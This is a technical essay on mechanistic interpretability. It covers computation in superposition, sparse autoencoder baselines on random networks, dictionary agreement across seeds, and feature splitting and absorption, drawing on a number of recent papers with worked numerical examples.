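Suppose 10,000 neurons each read a tenth of the 1,000 variables. Any two variables then share about 100 neurons. If only A and B are active, all the neurons they share have the value 1, and so does the average over those neurons. If only A and C are active, about 10 of those 100 neurons also read C and respond, so the average is about 0.1. If only C and D are active, it is about 0.01. The layer has about a fiftieth as many neurons as the obvious solution, and it still computes every pair with modest errors as long as few variables are active.

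For their proofs, Hänni and colleagues require more than a dividing line between inputs with and without a property. They say that activations $a(x)$ represent a property $f_k$ linearly, with interference $\varepsilon$, if some reading vector $r_k$ satisfies

$$|\,r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)\,| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$. With a mere dividing line, the readings for "present" and "absent" could be almost equal, and the next layer might be unable to combine the property with another.

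If the error and the maximum number of active variables are fixed, the number of neurons in the construction grows only as a power of the logarithm of $m$, the number of variables. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the network needs more neurons, roughly $\sqrt m$ according to a theorem in the paper and $m^{2/3}$ according to its abstract. Both figures are far below the roughly $m^2/2$ neurons of the obvious solution.

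Errors build up when one such layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce the errors. A deep network of width $d$ can then emulate sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of active variables. For a width of 10,000, that is about a million. Small disturbances should have little effect on the output of such a network. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on the language model GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation hardly altered the output, and they count this as weak evidence for error correction.

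They prove these results only for sparse variables that are either 0 or 1. They consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of a real network's variables are sparse.

### Many small circuits in one network

A language model probably does more with its variables than compute ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extend the idea from logic gates to small neural networks embedded in a larger one. They assign each neuron of a small network to many neurons of the large one and average these to recover its value, so a clash on one of them causes little error. In their analysis, the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons, limits how many small networks fit. This makes sense because the weights have to specify what each small network does.

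Their calculation of how errors pass from layer to layer was wrong, and errors in the original construction grow too fast. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) presents a corrected version. Suppose that the large network has $D$ neurons per layer, each circuit needs $d$ neurons per layer, and at most $z$ circuits are active at once. Up to logarithms and constants, the number of circuits that fit is then

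$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

With 10,000 neurons per layer, circuits 10 neurons wide and 10 circuits active at once, the formula gives 10,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each circuit had its own neurons. But if 100 circuits are active at once, the formula gives only 100, which is worse than not sharing neurons. Computing in superposition therefore requires circuits to be active much more rarely than the word "sparse" suggests.

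According to the same analysis, the number of variables a layer can store without computing on them grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits grows only with the square of the width. The number of directions that could fit in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how many the network can use.

The difference comes from noise that passes through inactive circuits. Active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights still act on this leakage and return some of it to the active circuits as noise. The construction suppresses most of the noise with the flat part of the ReLU, which works only if each circuit uses a small share of the neurons.

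*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-set weights that implement many circuits for rotating two-dimensional inputs. The framework worked where $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004. Superposition means that $Td$ is larger than $D$, so under this condition a circuit can take up at most 0.4 per cent of the network's width. That left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

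Some limits apply to every construction. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m'$ variables takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons and $m' \log m'$ parameters. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, that is a few thousand neurons but more than ten million parameters. Computing every possible pair can take less, because the network doesn't have to record which pairs matter.

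### Do trained networks compute this way?

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The best-known attempt to determine whether training does so was flawed at first.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs, a set-up they called compressed computation. A residual connection carried $x$ to the output, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions. Computing half of these functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

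Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the set-up. Braun and colleagues had embedded the inputs along random directions that were not quite at right angles, so the residual connection mixed a little of each input into the outputs for the others. This amounts to training the neurons on the target

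$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ is the mixing matrix. With $M$ set to zero, the network did no better than the solution that ignores half the inputs. As Bhagat and colleagues increased the mixing from zero, the error fell almost in a straight line before rising again at high levels. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, and the error immediately rose to at least 0.083. The network had been exploiting the mixing, not computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

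Changing the loss function produced a different result. *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* (2026) describes a version without the residual connection, trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This gives large errors much more weight. One error of 0.8 adds as much to the squared loss as four errors of 0.4. With the fourth power, it adds four times as much as those four together, so ignoring half the inputs becomes a poor strategy.

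The network trained in this way handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input had large positive weights to a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and small negative weights to the others. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's codeword, the second input's output was the strongest in every case they tested. When they replaced the weights with a simplified version that kept the codewords but had only three adjustable numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave a solution of this kind, while squared error still led the network to ignore half the inputs.

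Other small networks have learned similar or related schemes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) explains several trained networks by reading directly from their weights which overlapping sets of neurons they assign to variables. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames relied partly on the mechanism that the researchers had built by hand and partly on neurons that did not use it.

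Trained networks do not always follow the theoretical constructions. For the task of computing every AND, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports a dense solution, in which every neuron helps to compute every output, whereas Hänni and colleagues' construction uses a small set of neurons for each pair. The trained network's solution may be dense partly because there was no noise from earlier layers. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind *Circuits in Superposition 2* found that one-layer networks connected circuits sparsely to neurons only when she added noise to the inputs. But the network trained on the fourth power of the error learned sparse codewords without added noise, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

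These experiments show that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in networks with one hidden layer. They are weaker evidence about language models, for two reasons. First, the most damaging noise appears only from the second layer on, so a network with one layer never has to suppress it. Second, language models are trained to predict the next token, whereas these networks were trained to minimise the square or the fourth power of an error on a list of known variables. Changing the exponent from 2 to 4 changed the solution, so we cannot assume that next-token training favours the same one.

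### Directions left over from a computation

Even if a network does compute in superposition, not every sparse direction in it is a variable. Take a layer that computes $x^2$ for whole numbers from 0 to 3, using three ReLU neurons with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 and output weights 1, 2 and 2:

$$x^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$$

| $x$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
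|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The next layer receives only the dot product of the activation with (1, 2, 2). Moving the activation along (2, −1, 0) or (0, 1, −1) doesn't change this dot product, because both vectors are at right angles to (1, 2, 2). For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation (3, 2, 1) gives (5, 1, 1), and the output is still 9. The rest of the network therefore uses only one of the three dimensions that the neurons span.

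An SAE trained on these neurons has no access to the output weights. If it had three latents, it could learn one for each nonzero value of $x$ and rebuild every activation perfectly with at most one latent active at a time. Ignoring length, their writing directions would be (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). Each latent would have a precise label, such as "$x$ is 2", and would be sparse if $x$ is zero on nearly all inputs. But none of these directions is the one the next layer reads.

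The neurons are equally misleading. If $x$ is rarely nonzero, all three are sparse, and neuron 3 is active exactly when $x$ is above 2. Setting it to zero when $x$ is 3 changes the output from 9 to 7, even though nothing later in the network uses "$x$ above 2" as a variable.

The thresholds are part of how the layer computes a square, and they explain the calculation as three straight pieces of a curve. But listing "$x$ above 2" among the concepts that the network represents would suggest that this threshold has a separate purpose, which it doesn't.

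The output weights show which direction matters when there is a single function, but they show much less in a large layer. For example, an MLP with 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions of sparse variables, each with 10 neurons, and write the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Every neuron would take part in about 20 functions. Each function's activity would lie in a ten-dimensional space, and these spaces would overlap heavily because they share only 40,000 dimensions. Only one direction in each space may matter to later layers, in which case the other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation.

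The output weights rule out some directions, since at most 10,000 of the 40,000 dimensions can affect the stream. They don't identify the 80,000 directions that matter, because those overlap within the remaining space. An SAE trained on the neurons would probably divide each ten-dimensional space along different directions. If one of the functions dealt with dates, several latents would be active only on texts containing dates. These latents would look interpretable, and people reading the examples might notice only that the labels fit imperfectly.

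An SAE trained on the residual stream avoids this case, because the by-products disappear when the MLP writes its result. But if a function takes several layers to compute, its intermediate results pass through the stream, and later layers may use only some combination of them.

Some readable directions serve no purpose in the network. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights represents the AND of every pair of its inputs, in their strict sense, provided that few inputs are active. If two independent variables are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, their AND is active on one input in 10,000, so it is much sparser than either variable and has an obvious label. Hänni and colleagues therefore caution that reading a concept from the activations, or even finding a direction that explains 80 per cent of the variance, is not strong evidence that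 the network uses the concept.

### From stored variables to learned latents

Superposition is a good explanation of why a network *would* have sparse directions. If variables are rare enough, a layer can store many more of them than it has dimensions and compute with more of them than it has neurons. The toy models show that ordinary training can find such solutions. Elhage and colleagues think superposition probably carries over to large networks, since it explains the mixed responses of single neurons, but they are much less sure that the geometry does.

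However, a researcher with a dictionary has to infer variables from directions, which is the reverse of this argument. A latent may correspond to a stored variable, two merged variables, a by-product of a calculation or a combination that happens to be readable. All four can be sparse and have sensible labels. The parcel network also showed that the success of a dictionary larger than the layer does not prove that superposition is present. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the interpretable directions that SAEs find support the hypothesis.

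Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, use sparse coding to separate overlapping variables and behavioural tests to check whether the results match human concepts. Such tests can show that a latent means something to people, but not that the network uses it. In the squaring layer, the latent for "$x$ is 2" would pass easily, even though the next layer uses only $x^2$.

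## Can they come from the data or the method instead of the network?

The unused directions in the squaring layer were at least by-products of something the network computed. Other sparse directions may have even less to do with the network, and could reflect patterns in the data that researchers run through it or accidents of the SAE's training.

### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

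Consider a network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs their sum. If $y$ equals $x^2$ in all the data, the activations lie on a parabola. For $x$ from 0 to 3, they are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The network doesn't use this curve. It would add 5 and 1 just as well, although (5, 1) is far from the parabola.

An SAE trained on these activations will still fit the curve. Three latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, with at most one active at a time. The latent for $x = 2$ could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x - y - 3)$, which is 1 at (2, 4) and 0 at the other three points, and then write the vector (2, 4). The label "$x$ is 2" fits this latent perfectly, even though the network uses only $x + y$.

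If the same network runs on data in which $y$ equals $2x$, every point lies on a single line, so one latent that writes along (1, 2) is enough. The dictionary shrinks from three latents to one even though the network's weights have not changed.

Text contains far more structure of this kind, because it reflects more regularities of the world than a network of limited size can learn to use. Many of the unused ones will still leave traces in the activations, since the network computes them from the text. These traces will often be sparse, because most things that people write about come up rarely.

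This worry applies less to a language model than to the adding network. Representing what a text is about, such as bridges or immunology, helps a model predict the next token, so training favors it. But the model's computation need not depend on the dictionary's divisions. In GPT-2 small, for example, the representations of a token's position in the text lie along a curve, and an SAE trained on the input to the first layer learns many latents that each cover a short stretch of it.

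### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

If the data alone can produce sparse, readable latents, such latents should appear even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They compared five versions of each model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

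| Version | Weights of the layers | Vectors for the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Step 0 | Values before any training | Values before any training |
| Re-randomised | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Noise of the same kind |
| Re-randomised, token vectors kept | Noise of the same kind | As trained |
| Control | As trained | New noise every time a token occurs |

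The control shows what failure looks like. In it, a word such as "small" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so a latent has no stable pattern to detect.

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream at several depths, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at once. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

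In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random networks scored lower than the trained one in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern, and the random networks were generally closer to the trained one than to the control. These results held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size on one of the smaller models, and when they trained SAEs for two of the models on a billion tokens.

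Comparing the model's predictions with and without reconstructed activations was of no use here, because a random network predicts very badly either way.

### Words in one network, spelling in the other

The latents of trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens they responded to. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a latent was most active and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $t$. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

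$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token, and it rises as the latent's activity spreads over more tokens. It increased from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in every layer of random networks.

In one random network, a latent at layer 28 was active on the letters "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Another, at layer 20, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, the name of a lighting company and the name of the film hero Tony Stark. These latents respond to a piece of spelling regardless of what it means in context.

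Trained networks have many latents like this too. One at layer 4 of the largest Pythia model responds mostly to the word "black", with an entropy of 0.096 and a description score of 0.993. But the same model has a latent at layer 20 that responds to pieces of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. Its entropy is 0.639, and it still scores 0.900. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and were easy to describe.

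In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the study's scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest to describe, as the description only has to name the token. The thread also cites a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights. The resulting dictionary contained many single-token latents, and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents. The researchers could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training the model creates more structure than the distribution of tokens provides.

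Heap and colleagues write that their results do not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. They criticize the average score, which hides the difference between a latent for a word fragment and a latent for surnames.

### Why random networks have sparse directions

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A random network might preserve sparse structure already in its input, or it might add some of its own.

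Preservation is easy to see for a single matrix. Suppose the input $x$ is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is sparse, the columns of $D$ are the directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

This is again a sum of a few directions, now the columns of $WD$, with the same sparse strengths $z$, even if the matrix has learned nothing. In a transformer, each activation starts out as the vector of one token, and any particular token is rare, so the input already has plenty of sparse structure for the matrix to pass on.

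Heap and colleagues tested what nonlinear layers do to sparsity by passing two kinds of input through an untrained MLP. One kind was generated from 512 sparse variables in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and the other was Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Before the MLP, an SAE could rebuild the sparse inputs with far less activity than it needed for the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller because the outputs were fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Word vectors from the GloVe collection also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through an untrained MLP. Random networks may therefore both preserve sparsity in their inputs and add to it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

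The fact that a direction is sparse and easy to describe therefore doesn't show that the network learned it. A trained network may still use such a direction, because where a direction comes from is a separate question from whether the network uses it. A trained model almost certainly makes some use of which token it is reading, but an SAE could find a direction for "small" whether or not the layers above have learned to use it.

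### Random dictionaries for trained networks

One can also turn the experiment around by keeping the trained network and making the dictionary random. This is what Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- Frozen decoder: the writing directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the constants learn.
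- Soft-frozen decoder: the writing directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.)
- Frozen encoder: the reading directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to cut a latent off and what to write.

All the dictionaries for Gemma had 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives Korznikov and colleagues' results at layer 12 for BatchTopK, a popular type of SAE that limits the average number of active latents per token across a batch. About 160 latents were active per token, and each figure is an average of three runs.

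| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The second and third rows cover concepts such as a text's language, its sentiment and a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5 on these rows. The last row covers edits such as making the network place Paris in Japan while still saying that its inhabitants speak French. On automatic description, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

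Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs. They made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two SAE types, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, detected concepts significantly better with a single latent in 21, and edited facts significantly better in 20. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the remaining comparisons don't establish that the two are equal.

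The soft-frozen decoder, which does best, is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder had considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The concept detection score fell only slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637.

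Still, dictionaries with entirely random directions do surprisingly well. Part of the reason must be that the activations come from a trained network. If they carry information about a text's language, many ways of decomposing them will retain some of it. Selecting among the latents also improves the results. The detection test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without the concept, and with 73,728 to choose from, one is likely to do fairly well by luck. The editing test trains a mask that selects which latents to swap, so it can usefully combine latents that mean little individually.

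Better measures can distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using CLIP, a network that relates images to text. An existing measure, CKNNA, scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. The paper's own measures, which use concept annotations for the images, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both alternatives. So training a dictionary does seem to achieve something that the usual scores miss. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

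### How far two dictionaries agree

If a dictionary lists the network's own variables, retraining the SAE should produce the same list. Researchers can test this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in which such dictionaries sometimes overlapped by as little as 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that one should treat latents as a useful way of dividing up activations, not as a complete or universal set of features. SAEs trained on different datasets also learn noticeably different latents for the same network.

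Song and colleagues think this pessimism is premature, and propose a standard measure of agreement. Take two dictionaries with $n$ latents each and writing directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$. Pair every latent in one with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the pairing $M$ that makes the total similarity as large as possible, and take the average:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

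The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. Song and colleagues reached an MCC of about 0.80 with top-k SAEs on the activations of a language model. They also found that dictionaries with higher agreement had latents with more similar descriptions, so the MCC reflects a similarity that people would recognise.

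An average of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of the latents have an exact match and the rest have nothing similar, or that every latent is 37 degrees away from its partner. It also isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, which is a share of latents and not an average similarity. The measure uses only writing directions, so two latents can match perfectly and still be active on different inputs.

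The score expected by chance also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Song and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions. Top-k SAEs recovered these with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ordinary SAEs with a ReLU. But two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the ordinary SAEs had found almost nothing. In thousands of dimensions the chance level is much lower, and a score of 0.80 is far above it.

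### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The 0.97 has a theory behind it. Suppose each activation really is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary $A$, so that $x = Af$, where the list of strengths $f$ has at most $k$ entries other than zero. Whether we can recover the strengths depends on what Song and colleagues call the spark condition: for any two such lists $f$ and $f'$,

$$Af = Af' \ \text{ implies } \ f = f'$$

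The condition is that no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions produce the same activation. This holds exactly when any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent, so $2k$ can't be larger than the number of dimensions. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the condition for $k = 1$, but fail it for $k = 2$ if strengths can be negative, because $a + b = -c$.

A known theorem then implies that some sets of examples determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries both meet the condition and rebuild such a set exactly with $k$ latents per example, they are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. This holds even when there are more directions than dimensions. Song and colleagues argue that top-k SAEs come close to these requirements, because they enforce the limit of $k$ latents directly and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero.

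Real dictionaries are a long way from meeting them. Their reconstructions are not exact, and the set of examples in the theorem is enormous. It has

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

members for a dictionary of $d$ latents. In the artificial test, with 16 latents and $k = 3$, that is 940,800. The experiment needed only 50,000 examples, so far fewer can be enough in practice. But for 16,384 latents with 50 active, the formula gives a number with nearly 300 digits. The theorem explains why agreement is possible in principle, and guarantees nothing about a dictionary for a language model.

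SAEs have had mixed results on harder artificial tests. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and L0. When every direction was equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK, for example, found three).

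When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Top-k recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. So a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. This test may be harsher than reality in one way, because it had 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions in the SAEs for Gemma.

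### How training gets stuck

Even where a correct dictionary exists, training may not find it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified loss for very sparse data, where usually only one true direction is present at a time. If the dictionary has more latents than there are true directions, many settings of the weights bring this loss to zero, and some recover none of the true directions.

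Tang and colleagues also describe training that stops at a poor solution. Their example has two true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first latent reads along (1, 1) and writes (½, ½), while the second is never active.

| Input | Value of the first latent | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ |
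| (0, 1) | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ |

The total error is 1, although giving each direction its own latent would bring it to 0. No small change to the first latent reduces the error. If its output moves towards (1, 0), the reconstruction of (0, 1) worsens by at least as much as the reconstruction of (1, 0) improves. The second latent is never active, so it receives no gradient and never changes.

The network represents the two unrelated things in directions at right angles to each other, but the SAE merges them into one latent. A researcher who looked at this dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network had merged them, as the toy models with too few dimensions did.

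A common remedy is to restart dead latents during training, and Tang and colleagues' analysis helps explain why this works. They also propose holding some latents fixed at directions that researchers already know, which improved recovery in their experiments. This requires reliable knowledge of some of the directions, which is hard to get in a language model.

### Agreement is not evidence of use

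Song and colleagues make a good case for measuring consistency. If latents change from run to run, researchers have to interpret every dictionary afresh and can't check one another's findings. A latent that recurs across runs is also less likely to be an accident of training. But they describe such a latent as a stable abstraction learned from the data distribution, and the parabola also produced stable patterns in the data.

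In the parcel network, dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree perfectly on the four products even though the next layer reads weight and length. No two products have activations that point in the same direction, so a dictionary of products meets the uniqueness condition for one active latent at a time. Without a constant vector, it is the only dictionary of four latents that reconstructs every activation exactly under that limit. Every run that reaches zero error would therefore learn this dictionary, and the MCC between any two such runs would be 1.

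Changing the data would reveal more than changing the seed. If the shop replaced its guitars with skis, a new dictionary would have a latent for skis instead of guitars, even though the network hadn't changed. But the dictionary would still have latents for mugs, umbrellas and dumbbells, and the network doesn't use those either.

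## Is a single sparse direction the right unit?

Even if the network uses everything a dictionary captures, the dictionary may split it into the wrong units, because the split that needs the fewest active latents may not be the one later layers use.

### Coloured shapes

Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. It has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways.

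| Latents in the dictionary | Active on a blue square | L0 | Sum of the latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | Blue square | 1 | 1.41 |
| Blue, red, square, circle | Blue and square | 2 | 2 |

The sum for the pair dictionary is √2, the length of the vector we get by adding "blue" and "square". So the pair dictionary has the lower penalty whether the penalty is the number of active latents or the sum of their values. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the pair dictionary also has the lower total loss, whatever the weight of the penalty.

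Pair latents are sometimes less sparse than separate latents for colours and shapes. Suppose an activation contains $k$ colours and $k$ shapes at once, and each pair latent is active whenever its colour and its shape are both present. The pair dictionary then has $k^2$ active latents and the separate one has $2k$. The pair dictionary therefore has fewer active latents when $k$ is 1 (1 versus 2), the same number when $k$ is 2 (4 each), and more when $k$ is 3 (9 versus 6). But even when $k$ is 3, an SAE's L1 penalty would be lower with pairs, since each of the nine latents would need a value of only √2/3. Those values add up to about 4.2, compared with 6 for separate colours and shapes.

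Neither measure depends on what later layers do. If one later neuron responds to anything blue and another to any square, the network's variables are colour and shape. If the only later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$, the pair is a more sensible unit. The activations are identical in both cases, so an SAE trained on them alone cannot distinguish the two networks.

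Making the dictionary larger can also move it further from the network's own variables. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a version with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, but it is too small to represent all nine pairs. A dictionary of nine can give each pair its own latent, which halves its L0.

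### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity has a similar effect when one property implies another, as "comma" implies "punctuation mark". A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that track the first letter of a token. They used Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In one of its dictionaries for layer 0, latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier that used both latents recognised the letter much better than one that used either alone. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such a split a serious problem, because both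 latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful.

They were more worried about feature absorption, in which a general latent seems intact but fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover. At layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But it is inactive on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead.

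The model still represented the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues gave it a few example words with their first letters, prompted it for the first letter of "short", and measured the score for S minus the average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced this difference far more than zeroing any other latent did.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether latent 1085 was supplying the first letter or something else about the word. They had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise tokens starting with S from the activations. The writing direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. When they removed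 that direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so the latent labelled "short" was supplying the first-letter information that the latent labelled "starts with S" usually supplies.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy experiment with known variables. They placed four directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. They then changed the data so that the second direction occurred only with the first. The first latent stopped being active on inputs with both directions, and the second latent wrote the sum of the two.

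Absorption lowers L0, the average number of active latents, without reducing accuracy. With one latent for each true direction, L0 is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40. With absorption, the first latent is active on only 20 per cent of inputs, and L0 falls to 0.35. All four true directions are linear and sparse, as the SAE approach assumes, so neither superposition nor nonlinearity causes the absorption.

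The first latent still writes the right direction, but its rule for when to activate is wrong. The examples that activate it most strongly show no sign of this error, so a researcher who relied on one such latent to detect bias or deception might never notice the cases that other latents had absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so removing it from the original token has little effect.

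### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they compared SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent contributed information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented much the same information, and the new latent duplicated it. In that case, they could swap the overlapping latents between the dictionaries instead of adding new ones.

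Trying every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the latents by their writing directions. They counted a GPT-2 latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one reduced the error by almost 10 per cent.

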